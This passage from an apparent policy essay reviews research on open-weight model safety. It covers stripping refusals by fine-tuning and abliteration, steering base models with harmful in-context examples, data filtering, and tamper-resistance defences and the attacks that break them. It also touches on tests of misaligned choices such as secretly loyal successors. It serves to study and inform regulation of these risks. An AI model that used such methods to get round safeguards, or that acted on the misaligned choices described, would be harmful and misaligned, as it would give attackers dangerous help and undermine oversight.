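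Dombrowski and colleagues try to meet this objection by measuring knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they use multiple-choice questions on topics relevant to weapons, which are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. For willingness, they use openly dangerous requests and record how often the model complies. They multiply the two:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

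The safety gap is the value for the stripped model minus the value for the released one.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Suppose that removal raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. Multiplying compliance by accuracy then gives a gap between the released and stripped versions of about 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) for the small model and about 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) for the large one. On this measure, most of the released Llama models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, except Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often even with its safeguards in place. The gap also widened with size in the Qwen family. A regulator who tested only released versions would see roughly constant risk across models whose stripped versions differ a great deal.

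The measure is crude. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still score about 25%, which inflates the figures for small models. Answering a harmless multiple-choice question is also much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that their product may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The finding that the gap widens is more believable than the gap's exact size, since it mostly reflects larger models knowing more, as expected.

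The same study, by Dombrowski and colleagues, is the best evidence on whether removing safety training damages a model. Its fine-tuned models typically did 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals when they answered harmless trivia questions in their own words, with smaller losses in larger models. This damage had not shown up on multiple-choice tests. Abliteration caused almost no loss. Lermen and colleagues saw no loss on two general tests, where their 70B model gained a point on each, and Volkov saw very little on exam-style questions.

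Removing safety training can reduce a model's ability, but someone who chooses the right method can largely avoid the loss. The researchers could not abliterate the 405B model on their hardware, so the result is untested at the largest size.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking exercises. They compared the results with the open Chinese models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model. For the biology comparison, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

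The biology training helped. The altered model scored above the researchers' estimate of expert performance on the long written questions about creating biological threats that the released model had declined to answer. It remained below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even with extra training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. The two models performed about equally on average in a set of outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

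*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a slightly different result for practical knowledge, in which gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model. The gap is about a point in both results, and the best models scored within five points of the estimate for human experts.

Training for hacking achieved little. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these results to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use, which brief specialised training did not fix. The released model had never refused any of these exercises, so the training had no refusals to remove.

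The contrast between biology and hacking helps in judging premise 1. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool, so much of the gain came from the part of the attack that took few resources. In hacking, the model was already limited by its abilities rather than by its safety training.

OpenAI had defined "High" biological capability in advance as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI reports that its internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. The researchers also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

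That comparison has errors in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they understate what an attacker could get from those models and make gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was. They also may not have found the most that gpt-oss could do, because they had little training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

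The reassuring result will also soon be out of date. It compares one model from August 2025 with o3, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, and expect open models to cross critical thresholds soon. Wallace and colleagues themselves thought that even small open models might eventually reach the High level. If safety training is still as easy to remove by then, protection will have to come from other measures.

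Both studies used tests that stand in for parts of a dangerous project, and did not measure harm itself. An attacker would also need materials, practical skill and the intention to cause harm, so the results are limited evidence of how much danger a release adds. This weakens premise 1 much less, because that premise only concerns whether safety training can be removed.

### Whom the remaining cost deters

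The few dollars and technical skill needed to remove safety training could still deter a casual user, but only until someone else posts a stripped version. Volkov notes that a good one for Llama 3 70B was publicly available within 20 days. Whoever removes the training can also share the change as an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy.

A downloaded model advertised as having its safeguards removed may not behave very differently from the official one, and a novice could have trouble telling whether it does. The abliterated Llama model that Han and Takahashi tested scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the original assistant. Perhaps the edit had largely failed, or perhaps the original already complied with many of the test requests.

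Safety training restrains only people who use the official version unmodified. Some of them might act on a harmful impulse if the model helped at once, but would not look for another model after a refusal. The removal studies cannot show how many such people there are, because every experiment starts with someone who has already decided to remove the safeguards. A pretrained checkpoint has no trained refusals to deter these impulsive users, so it matters how much help they could get from one without further work.

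## What a pretrained checkpoint can do on its own

Premise 2 is that anyone with a pretrained checkpoint can put it to harmful use with little extra work. A base model has no trained refusals to get past, but the user still has to get useful answers out of it. Researchers have gotten useful short written answers with a page or two of examples. Difficult reasoning and long tasks take more work, and researchers disagree about how much of the ability to do them the base model already has.

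### Why base models do not reliably follow instructions

A question alone doesn't specify what kind of text a base model should continue, since it could be the first line of an exam paper or a forum post. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists other failures besides adding more questions: the model repeats the question, adds background, or gives an incoherent or unhelpful answer.

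They also measured how much post-training changes what a model writes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked which tokens it ranked as most likely to come next. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Many of the remaining differences involved style or caution, with words such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

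This suggests that the base model already has most of the knowledge in the assistant's answers and mainly lacks the right opening. But the comparison overstates the base model's ability, because the researchers had it predict each token from the assistant's answer up to that point. On its own, a base model that picks one wrong word early can go on to produce a different kind of text. A small share of changed tokens may also matter a great deal, since a single "cannot" can decide whether an answer helps.

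### Steering a base model with examples

Lin and colleagues then supplied the opening themselves with a method called URIAL, which places a description of a helpful assistant and three sample questions with well-organised answers before the user's request. The added text is about 1,000 tokens long, and the method requires no training. OpenAI's models rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain question-and-answer template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above Meta's chat version at 4.67. The weaker Llama 2 7B rose from 2.90 to 4.33 but stayed below its chat version, which scored 4.47.

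The base model's answers also became safer, with the 70B model's safety score rising from 1.50 to 4.96. One of the three sample answers handles a morally sensitive question with care, and the model picked up that pattern.

Examples in a prompt can just as easily steer a base model towards harm. In *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote sample answers that comply with harmful requests and placed them before 240 new requests. These covered eight areas that OpenAI prohibits, such as malware, fraud and physical harm. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the chat version of each model on harmful data. The table gives the average of the five scores.

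| Model family | Base model, question alone | Base model, with examples | Chat version, fine-tuned for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 | 4.30 | 3.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.83 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.13 | 4.20 | 3.70 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 2.24 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| InternLM 7B | 2.59 | 3.99 | 2.96 |

Three examples were enough, and the technique also worked in Chinese, German and French, though somewhat less well. The content of the examples mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues used the URIAL prompt on the same harmful requests, Llama 2 70B scored only 1.22 for relevance, on a scale where refusals count as failures.

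These results support premise 2 for short written answers, but they probably overstate how well the base models did. The sample answers in the base models' prompts were long and detailed, and two of the five scores reward depth and detail. The fine-tuned chat models had no examples in their prompts, so the comparison favours the base models. GPT-4 judged how the answers read, and nobody tested whether they would work. The 7B Llama model scored slightly higher than the 70B one, which would be surprising if the scores measured real danger, since larger models know more.

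Both studies used models from 2023, and Wang and colleagues left newer and larger ones to future research. For recent base models, the better evidence on prompting comes from harmless tasks. In November 2026 the Russian technology company Yandex published a base model with 80 billion weights. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other recent base models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored close to zero on a set of programming problems when the prompt had no examples, but 38.1% when it had one worked example. Yandex's own model did better without an example (60.4%) than with one (50.5%), although the sampling settings also differed. Lialikova and colleagues explain that an example can limit how long a model reasons on hard problems.

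Examples can also mislead a base model. In one Yandex experiment, a prompt that mentioned Pushkin's year of birth led the model to answer questions about other dead writers' ages with their years of birth. The developers later removed this effect by varying the wording of the training data. Someone who steers a base model with examples has to notice such errors, which is harder for a novice in the subject.

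### Measuring ability over many attempts

A base model often fails at a problem on one attempt and solves it on another, because it draws each token at random from the likely ones. Researchers therefore use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Then

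pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. A model's score on a test is the average over all the problems.

Suppose a base model and a tuned model take a test with two problems, making ten attempts at each problem. The base model gets two attempts right on each problem. The tuned model gets nine right on one problem and none on the other.

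- With one attempt, the base model scores 20% and the tuned model 45%.
- With five attempts, the base model's score on each problem is 1 − C(8, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The tuned model is certain to solve one problem and never solves the other, so it scores 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They then tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

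| Stage of training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's score on one attempt but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. The reduction is less certain than the gain. Yue and colleagues also compared six reinforcement learning methods. At 256 attempts, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model's score, but none raised it by even one percentage point.

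### Evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens existing ability

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. They also checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers. Of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning.

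If post-training only sharpens abilities the base model already has, a better way of sampling answers from the base model should achieve much the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any further training. Their method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power, which favours the answers that were already most probable.

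This differs from lowering the model's "temperature", the usual way to make its output less random, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to one answer that starts with A, and 0.3 to each of two answers that start with B. Sharpening the choice of the first token favours B, because the B answers add up to 0.6. Raising the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power favours A, because the A answer gets 0.0256 and the B answers get 0.0081 each, or 0.0162 together. Computing this for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it with a program that writes a draft, repeatedly rewrites everything after a randomly chosen point, and decides whether to keep each rewrite largely by its probability under the base model.

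This sampling method raised the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised the base model's score to 78.5%. On a programming test, the sampling method scored 57.3% and the reinforcement-trained model 53.7%, although the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. The sampling method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary use. Lowering the temperature alone raised the mathematics score to 69.0%, so about three-quarters of the gain came from a setting that anyone running the model can change.

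Karan and Du's sampling method improved base models' reasoning much more than their responses to everyday requests. In a comparison of such responses graded by another model, the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-4 Turbo about 7% of the time with ordinary sampling and 9% with the method.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a short run of reinforcement learning on a small model (1.5 billion weights) mainly strengthened internal patterns linked to layout, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. When they added those patterns directly to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning (17.5%). These scores counted only correct answers in the required format. When the researchers counted correct answers in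 any format, the scores changed much less.

They also tested a related base model on 29 school-level problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after reinforcement learning. Without that training, the base model still solved each of them within 64 attempts. An evaluator who judges a base model on one neatly formatted answer will therefore underestimate it, perhaps by a lot.

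### Evidence that it adds new ability

Longer training may do more. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps in the same experiments, accuracy scored without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

Problems that a model cannot solve at all before training provide stronger evidence. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a small programming language based on a puzzle game, so that no model could have seen solutions to their problems in its training data. On one family of problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then trained the model in two stages, first giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarding only programs that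 passed every test. For about 450 steps of the second stage, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its score rose abruptly, eventually to 100%.

Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded what a model could solve on puzzles where the base model did poorly. In their own experiments, newly learned skills carried over to harder versions of the same problems and to new combinations, but rarely to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

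Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and training. Reinforcement learning cannot reward a solution that never appears, so with a simple reward it tends to reinforce what the model already does occasionally. It can go further if the developer rewards partial progress or trains for long enough. Zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't prove that the model lacked the ability, since a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would usually get the same result.

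For release rules, it hardly matters whether post-training created an ability or made an extremely rare one common. What people can get from a model depends on how many attempts they can run and check, and someone limited to a hundred is unlikely to find a solution that turns up once in 10,000.

Many of these experiments also start partway through post-training. Sun and colleagues started with an instruct model, as did Du and colleagues in most of their tests and Yue and colleagues in their programming tests. One of Karan and Du's three "base" models was also an instruct model. These comparisons measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model that already follows instructions, which is only part of the difference between a pretrained and a post-trained checkpoint.

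### Why many attempts help only if someone can check the answers

In the mathematics experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model solved 69.1% of the problems within 256 attempts at each. The researchers could identify the correct attempts because they had the answers. Someone without the answers would not know which of the 256 attempts to trust. If they picked one at random, they would be right 10.2% of the time, the same as if they had asked once.

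Programmers can often check a model's answers by running the code against tests. Agreement between attempts is a weaker substitute. Yandex's developers had about 29 million mathematics problems, most of them without reference answers. They generated eight solutions to each problem and kept those that reached the most common answer, provided at least four of the eight agreed. This works only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is least likely on the hardest problems.

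The same distinction applies to misuse. An attacker can often test code by running it. Checking a laboratory procedure takes materials, time and skill, and a wrong answer may be expensive or dangerous for the person who tries it. A high pass@k score would therefore be much weaker evidence that a model could help a novice in biology than in programming. Karan and Du's method is an exception because it produces one answer without a checker, but they tested it on fairly short problems.

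### Long tasks with tools

Models increasingly work as agents, which search the web, run programs and take many steps towards a goal. Reliability matters far more in this work than in answering a single question. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 82% of the time. At 90% per step, it will finish 12% of the time, and at 50%, about once in a million attempts. Real agents can sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so their success rates would be higher, but the calculation shows why sharpening alone can determine whether a model is useful as an agent.

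In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning also widens the range of tasks an agent can complete. They extended pass@k to pass@(k, T), where T is the number of times the agent may use its search tool in each attempt. Some questions need searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't make the second search, however many attempts it gets.

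With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of search, the model solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it. On mathematics problems without tools, it solved 84 of 100 both before and after. Zhai and colleagues present the search result as a real expansion of ability. But the trained model solved only five new questions and failed one that the original had solved, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment also started from an instruct model, which had already been post-trained. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations for the same training questions reduced the number solved to 73, so careless post-training can also narrow what a model can do.

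In recent work at Yandex, Lialikova and colleagues fine-tuned every base model on the same agent data before testing it because, they note, base models are not directly suited to acting as agents. Their scores therefore show what a base model can do after fine-tuning. They compared two checkpoints of their own model, from before and after a final stage of pretraining on reasoning and tool use. After identical fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint fixed 31.0% of the bugs in a standard software engineering test and the later one fixed 54.2%. So pretraining strongly affects how good an agent someone can build from a base model, but they still have to fine-tune it.

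### The growing share of post-training

If developers put more of their effort into post-training, anyone who starts from a base model has more left to add. Bengio and colleagues describe a trend towards gains from post-training, which suggests that post-training is taking a growing share of computing power. However, developers publish little about how they divide computing power between pretraining and post-training.

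The share also depends on where a developer draws the line. The final stage of Yandex's pretraining used 280 billion tokens, about 1.5% of the total of roughly 18 trillion. The material included worked reasoning and records of agents using tools, some of it from public post-training datasets and from Yandex's own reinforcement learning runs. The stage transformed the model's scores without examples in the prompt:

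| Test | Before the reasoning stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 mathematics contest, 32 attempts | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| HMMT February 2026 mathematics contest, 32 attempts | 24.3% | 96.9% |
| Codeforces programming problems, 8 attempts | 23.3% | 68.9% |

Another company could run the same training and call it post-training. Yandex published only the later checkpoint, so people who download this "base model" get much of what a rule might assume base models lack.

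A training stage's share of tokens is also a poor guide to its share of computing power. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate every attempt it learns from, including the failures. At their default settings, Sun and colleagues generated 768 attempts per training step, or about 345,000 over the 450 steps before their model's sudden improvement. A count of training data can easily miss a large amount of post-training compute, which matters because many laws set their thresholds by training compute.

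### What it costs to close the gap

For short written answers, the gap between a base model and an assistant is small and easy to close. It mainly takes a prompt of about a thousand tokens, which one person can write and share with everyone else. A novice still has to know that a base model needs such a prompt and a ready-made assistant doesn't. Premise 2 holds fairly well for this kind of use.

On mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, the base model can often solve as much as the tuned one if it uses more computation, which may mean nine times as many tokens with a better sampling method, or hundreds of attempts with a checker. Yue and colleagues tested base models of up to 32 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether this holds for the largest models after much longer reinforcement learning. The gap between base and tuned models may also grow as developers get better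 at training models on problems the models could not solve before.

Premise 2 is weakest for long tasks that use tools. A prompt is unlikely to be enough for these, and the holder needs training data, computing hardware and the skill to use them. Other people's models can supply some of the data. Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve problems previously beyond it after being fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This is called distillation, and it is simpler than reinforcement learning because the stronger model has already found the solutions.

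Fine-tuning may also make up for much of the missing reasoning practice. Before fine-tuning, the later of Lialikova and colleagues' two checkpoints led the earlier one by 72.6 percentage points on the HMMT contest with 32 attempts. After they fine-tuned both in the same way, it led by only 3.8 points with one attempt. The two leads are not directly comparable because the number of attempts differs, but the earlier checkpoint seems to have closed much of the gap.

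A team with money and experience could therefore turn a strong base model into a capable agent, while a novice probably could not. Few people would have a reason to try if the developer had also published an assistant version, since removing its safety training costs a few dollars and leaves most of its ability intact. The extra work matters most when a developer publishes a base model more capable than any available assistant. The need for that work then gives some protection, at least until someone uploads a finished version.

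## Safeguards built in during pretraining, and attempts to resist tampering

A base model can contain safeguards even if it hasn't been trained to refuse requests. During pretraining, a developer can leave out hazardous material so that the model never learns it, or add material meant to influence how the model later behaves. Leaving material out matters most for premise 1. Anyone with the weights can remove trained refusals with little computing power, but if the model never learned a dangerous fact, they have to teach it that fact, which takes suitable data as well as computing power.

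### How data filtering works

To leave hazardous material out of the pretraining data, a developer has to find it among hundreds of millions of documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biological knowledge related to weapons.

1. They took 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats and had a language model list the key terms.
2. A simple program searched all the training data for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and stayed in.
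3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored the flagged documents. This step spares harmless biology that happens to use the same words.
4. The researchers removed documents that scored above a threshold, made up the lost volume with other text, and trained a model from scratch on the result.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Filtering with the classifier removed only 5.0% in the final stage, so the stricter filter probably discarded a lot of harmless text.

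### The results of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They did no instruction tuning, so the experiment compares only pretrained checkpoints.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for more dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

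The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using the same documents that had supplied the filter's key terms. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights, each made after a small batch of text), covering about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as long as existing defences added after pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of those other defences. Filtering therefore seems to avoid the accidental damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training.

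In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a small obstacle. The runs took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can add a few thousand more at little cost. They expect suitable training data to be harder to get. The document collection they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would take more expertise. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether the need for data would hinder attackers much.

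The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A search tool could therefore supply some of the knowledge a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could look up the papers directly, so the model would add little. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test in large models.

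After pretraining, the researchers added a second defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It stopped the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers both trained the models further and supplied the information.

The models were weak even for their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than practical help with a weapon. The experiment shows that a pretrained checkpoint can have a fairly durable safeguard, but not how well it would work in a leading model.

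### Filtering in more detail and at larger scale

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping neighbouring fields such as biology. They removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a news story could lose its sentence about a disease and keep the rest.

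Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The 1/7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation, because the models they trained didn't span that wide a range of computing power. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and this trend is more informative than the exact figure. Safety training seems to show the opposite trend, since Ji and colleagues found that larger models initially lost it faster.

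Rathi and Radford also trained their largest models to follow instructions. The filtered models still scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so their lack of medical knowledge carried over from the pretrained checkpoint to the post-trained one. Filtering also didn't hinder safety training. When the researchers trained the models to refuse medical questions, the model pretrained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

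However, even a small increase in the share of mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

A result from a more capable model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, supports this caution. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data, but according to Casper and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues tested the model and found the filter ineffective. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

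### Shaping behaviour through pretraining data

Developers can also use pretraining data to influence what a model tends to do. Researchers call a model aligned if it behaves as its developers intend. Some worry that models learn to misbehave from the many stories and articles about AI systems misbehaving. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion weights each that differed only in the text about AI in their training data.

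Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. Invented documents about AI systems in such situations made up about 1% of the training data for two of the models. The researchers wrote these documents to match one set of questions and held back a second set to test whether the effect would extend to other questions. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

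| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference persisted after identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Much of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on seven ability tests.

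After post-training, the model that had been trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on unfiltered data, which is hard to explain. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. The test questions were simple, with two options and no real task to carry out. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning for reasoning.

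Later studies differ on how long such effects last. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles between pretraining and alignment training, and found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents they were trained on. According to a review of the evidence in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found improvements that can last through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

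Baines and colleagues' own experiments suggest that later training can easily override this kind of safeguard. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships under a charter of fair rules, and trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour saving money, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still described and endorsed the charter in conversation.

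So someone who holds the weights could probably use a small amount of data to reverse a tendency learned in pretraining. Such a tendency also protects less against misuse than missing knowledge does, because these studies mostly concern what a model does on its own initiative rather than what it can do for a malicious user. It may still matter to the many people who build on a base model without intending to change its values.

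### Defences added after pretraining

Another approach is to leave the pretraining data alone and make safety training harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a prominent method of this kind. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. The paper presents TAR as the first method to withstand its own demanding tests, and concludes that progress on tamper resistance is "tractable".

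Casper and colleagues report that designers of defences against tampering often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result in tests by other teams is several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the team that built the filter, so it warrants similar caution. However, Rathi and Radford separately found that filtering was harder to reverse than an established method for erasing knowledge after pretraining.

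Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tuning each attack to the model. They then scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the answers complied. To avoid counting broken models as dangerous, they included only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74 for compliance with harmful requests.

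Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The TAR version lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it got only about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some helped against a much weaker attack that used few training steps and little harmful data. Such defences may therefore be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against a determined attacker.

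In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that an attacker may not need fine-tuning at all. They tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Two simple, well-known techniques raised the success rate of harmful requests from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. On one test of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the rate rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. A request counted as successful if any of up to 96 variations of the attack worked, so a single attempt would usually succeed less often.

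According to Kuo and colleagues, both defences fail because they try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, when it has already learned much of the relevant knowledge in pretraining. The researchers' own improved defence lowered the success rates but didn't solve the problem. Filtering avoids this weakness because the model never learns that knowledge.

### Why the training stage can mislead a regulator

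Let U be a base model trained on unfiltered data, F a base model trained the same way on filtered data, and F⁺ an assistant built from F. R(c, b) is again the reachable capability of checkpoint c with a budget b of further work. For hazardous biology, the results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that

R(F, b) < R(U, b)

for budgets up to several thousand training steps. U and F are at the same training stage, yet they can differ as much in danger as a base model and an assistant built from it. Since ordinary post-training did not bring the missing medical knowledge back in Rathi and Radford's models, R(F⁺, b) is probably below R(U, b) as well.

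Lighter duties for base models would then let a developer publish U on easier terms than F⁺, although U is more dangerous to release. Stricter duties for base models would penalise F for lacking refusals that an attacker could remove from an assistant anyway.

Hossain and colleagues' results also suggest that training stage is a poor predictor of danger. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, average scores after malicious attacks were between 0.82 and 0.85 for both base and post-trained versions. The base versions generally ended up somewhat more harmful in the Qwen3 family, while the instruct versions did in the Llama 3 family, apparently because they wrote better answers.

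None of this counts against a single rule for both checkpoints of a model, since an assistant normally inherits the gaps in its base model's knowledge unless the developer later restores the missing material. Rathi and Radford say developers could do this reasonably efficiently, and suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method from July 2026 that confines hazardous knowledge to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. With either approach, versions of one model could differ greatly in knowledge for reasons unrelated to whether they have had safety training.

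### Whether filtering works for skills as well as facts

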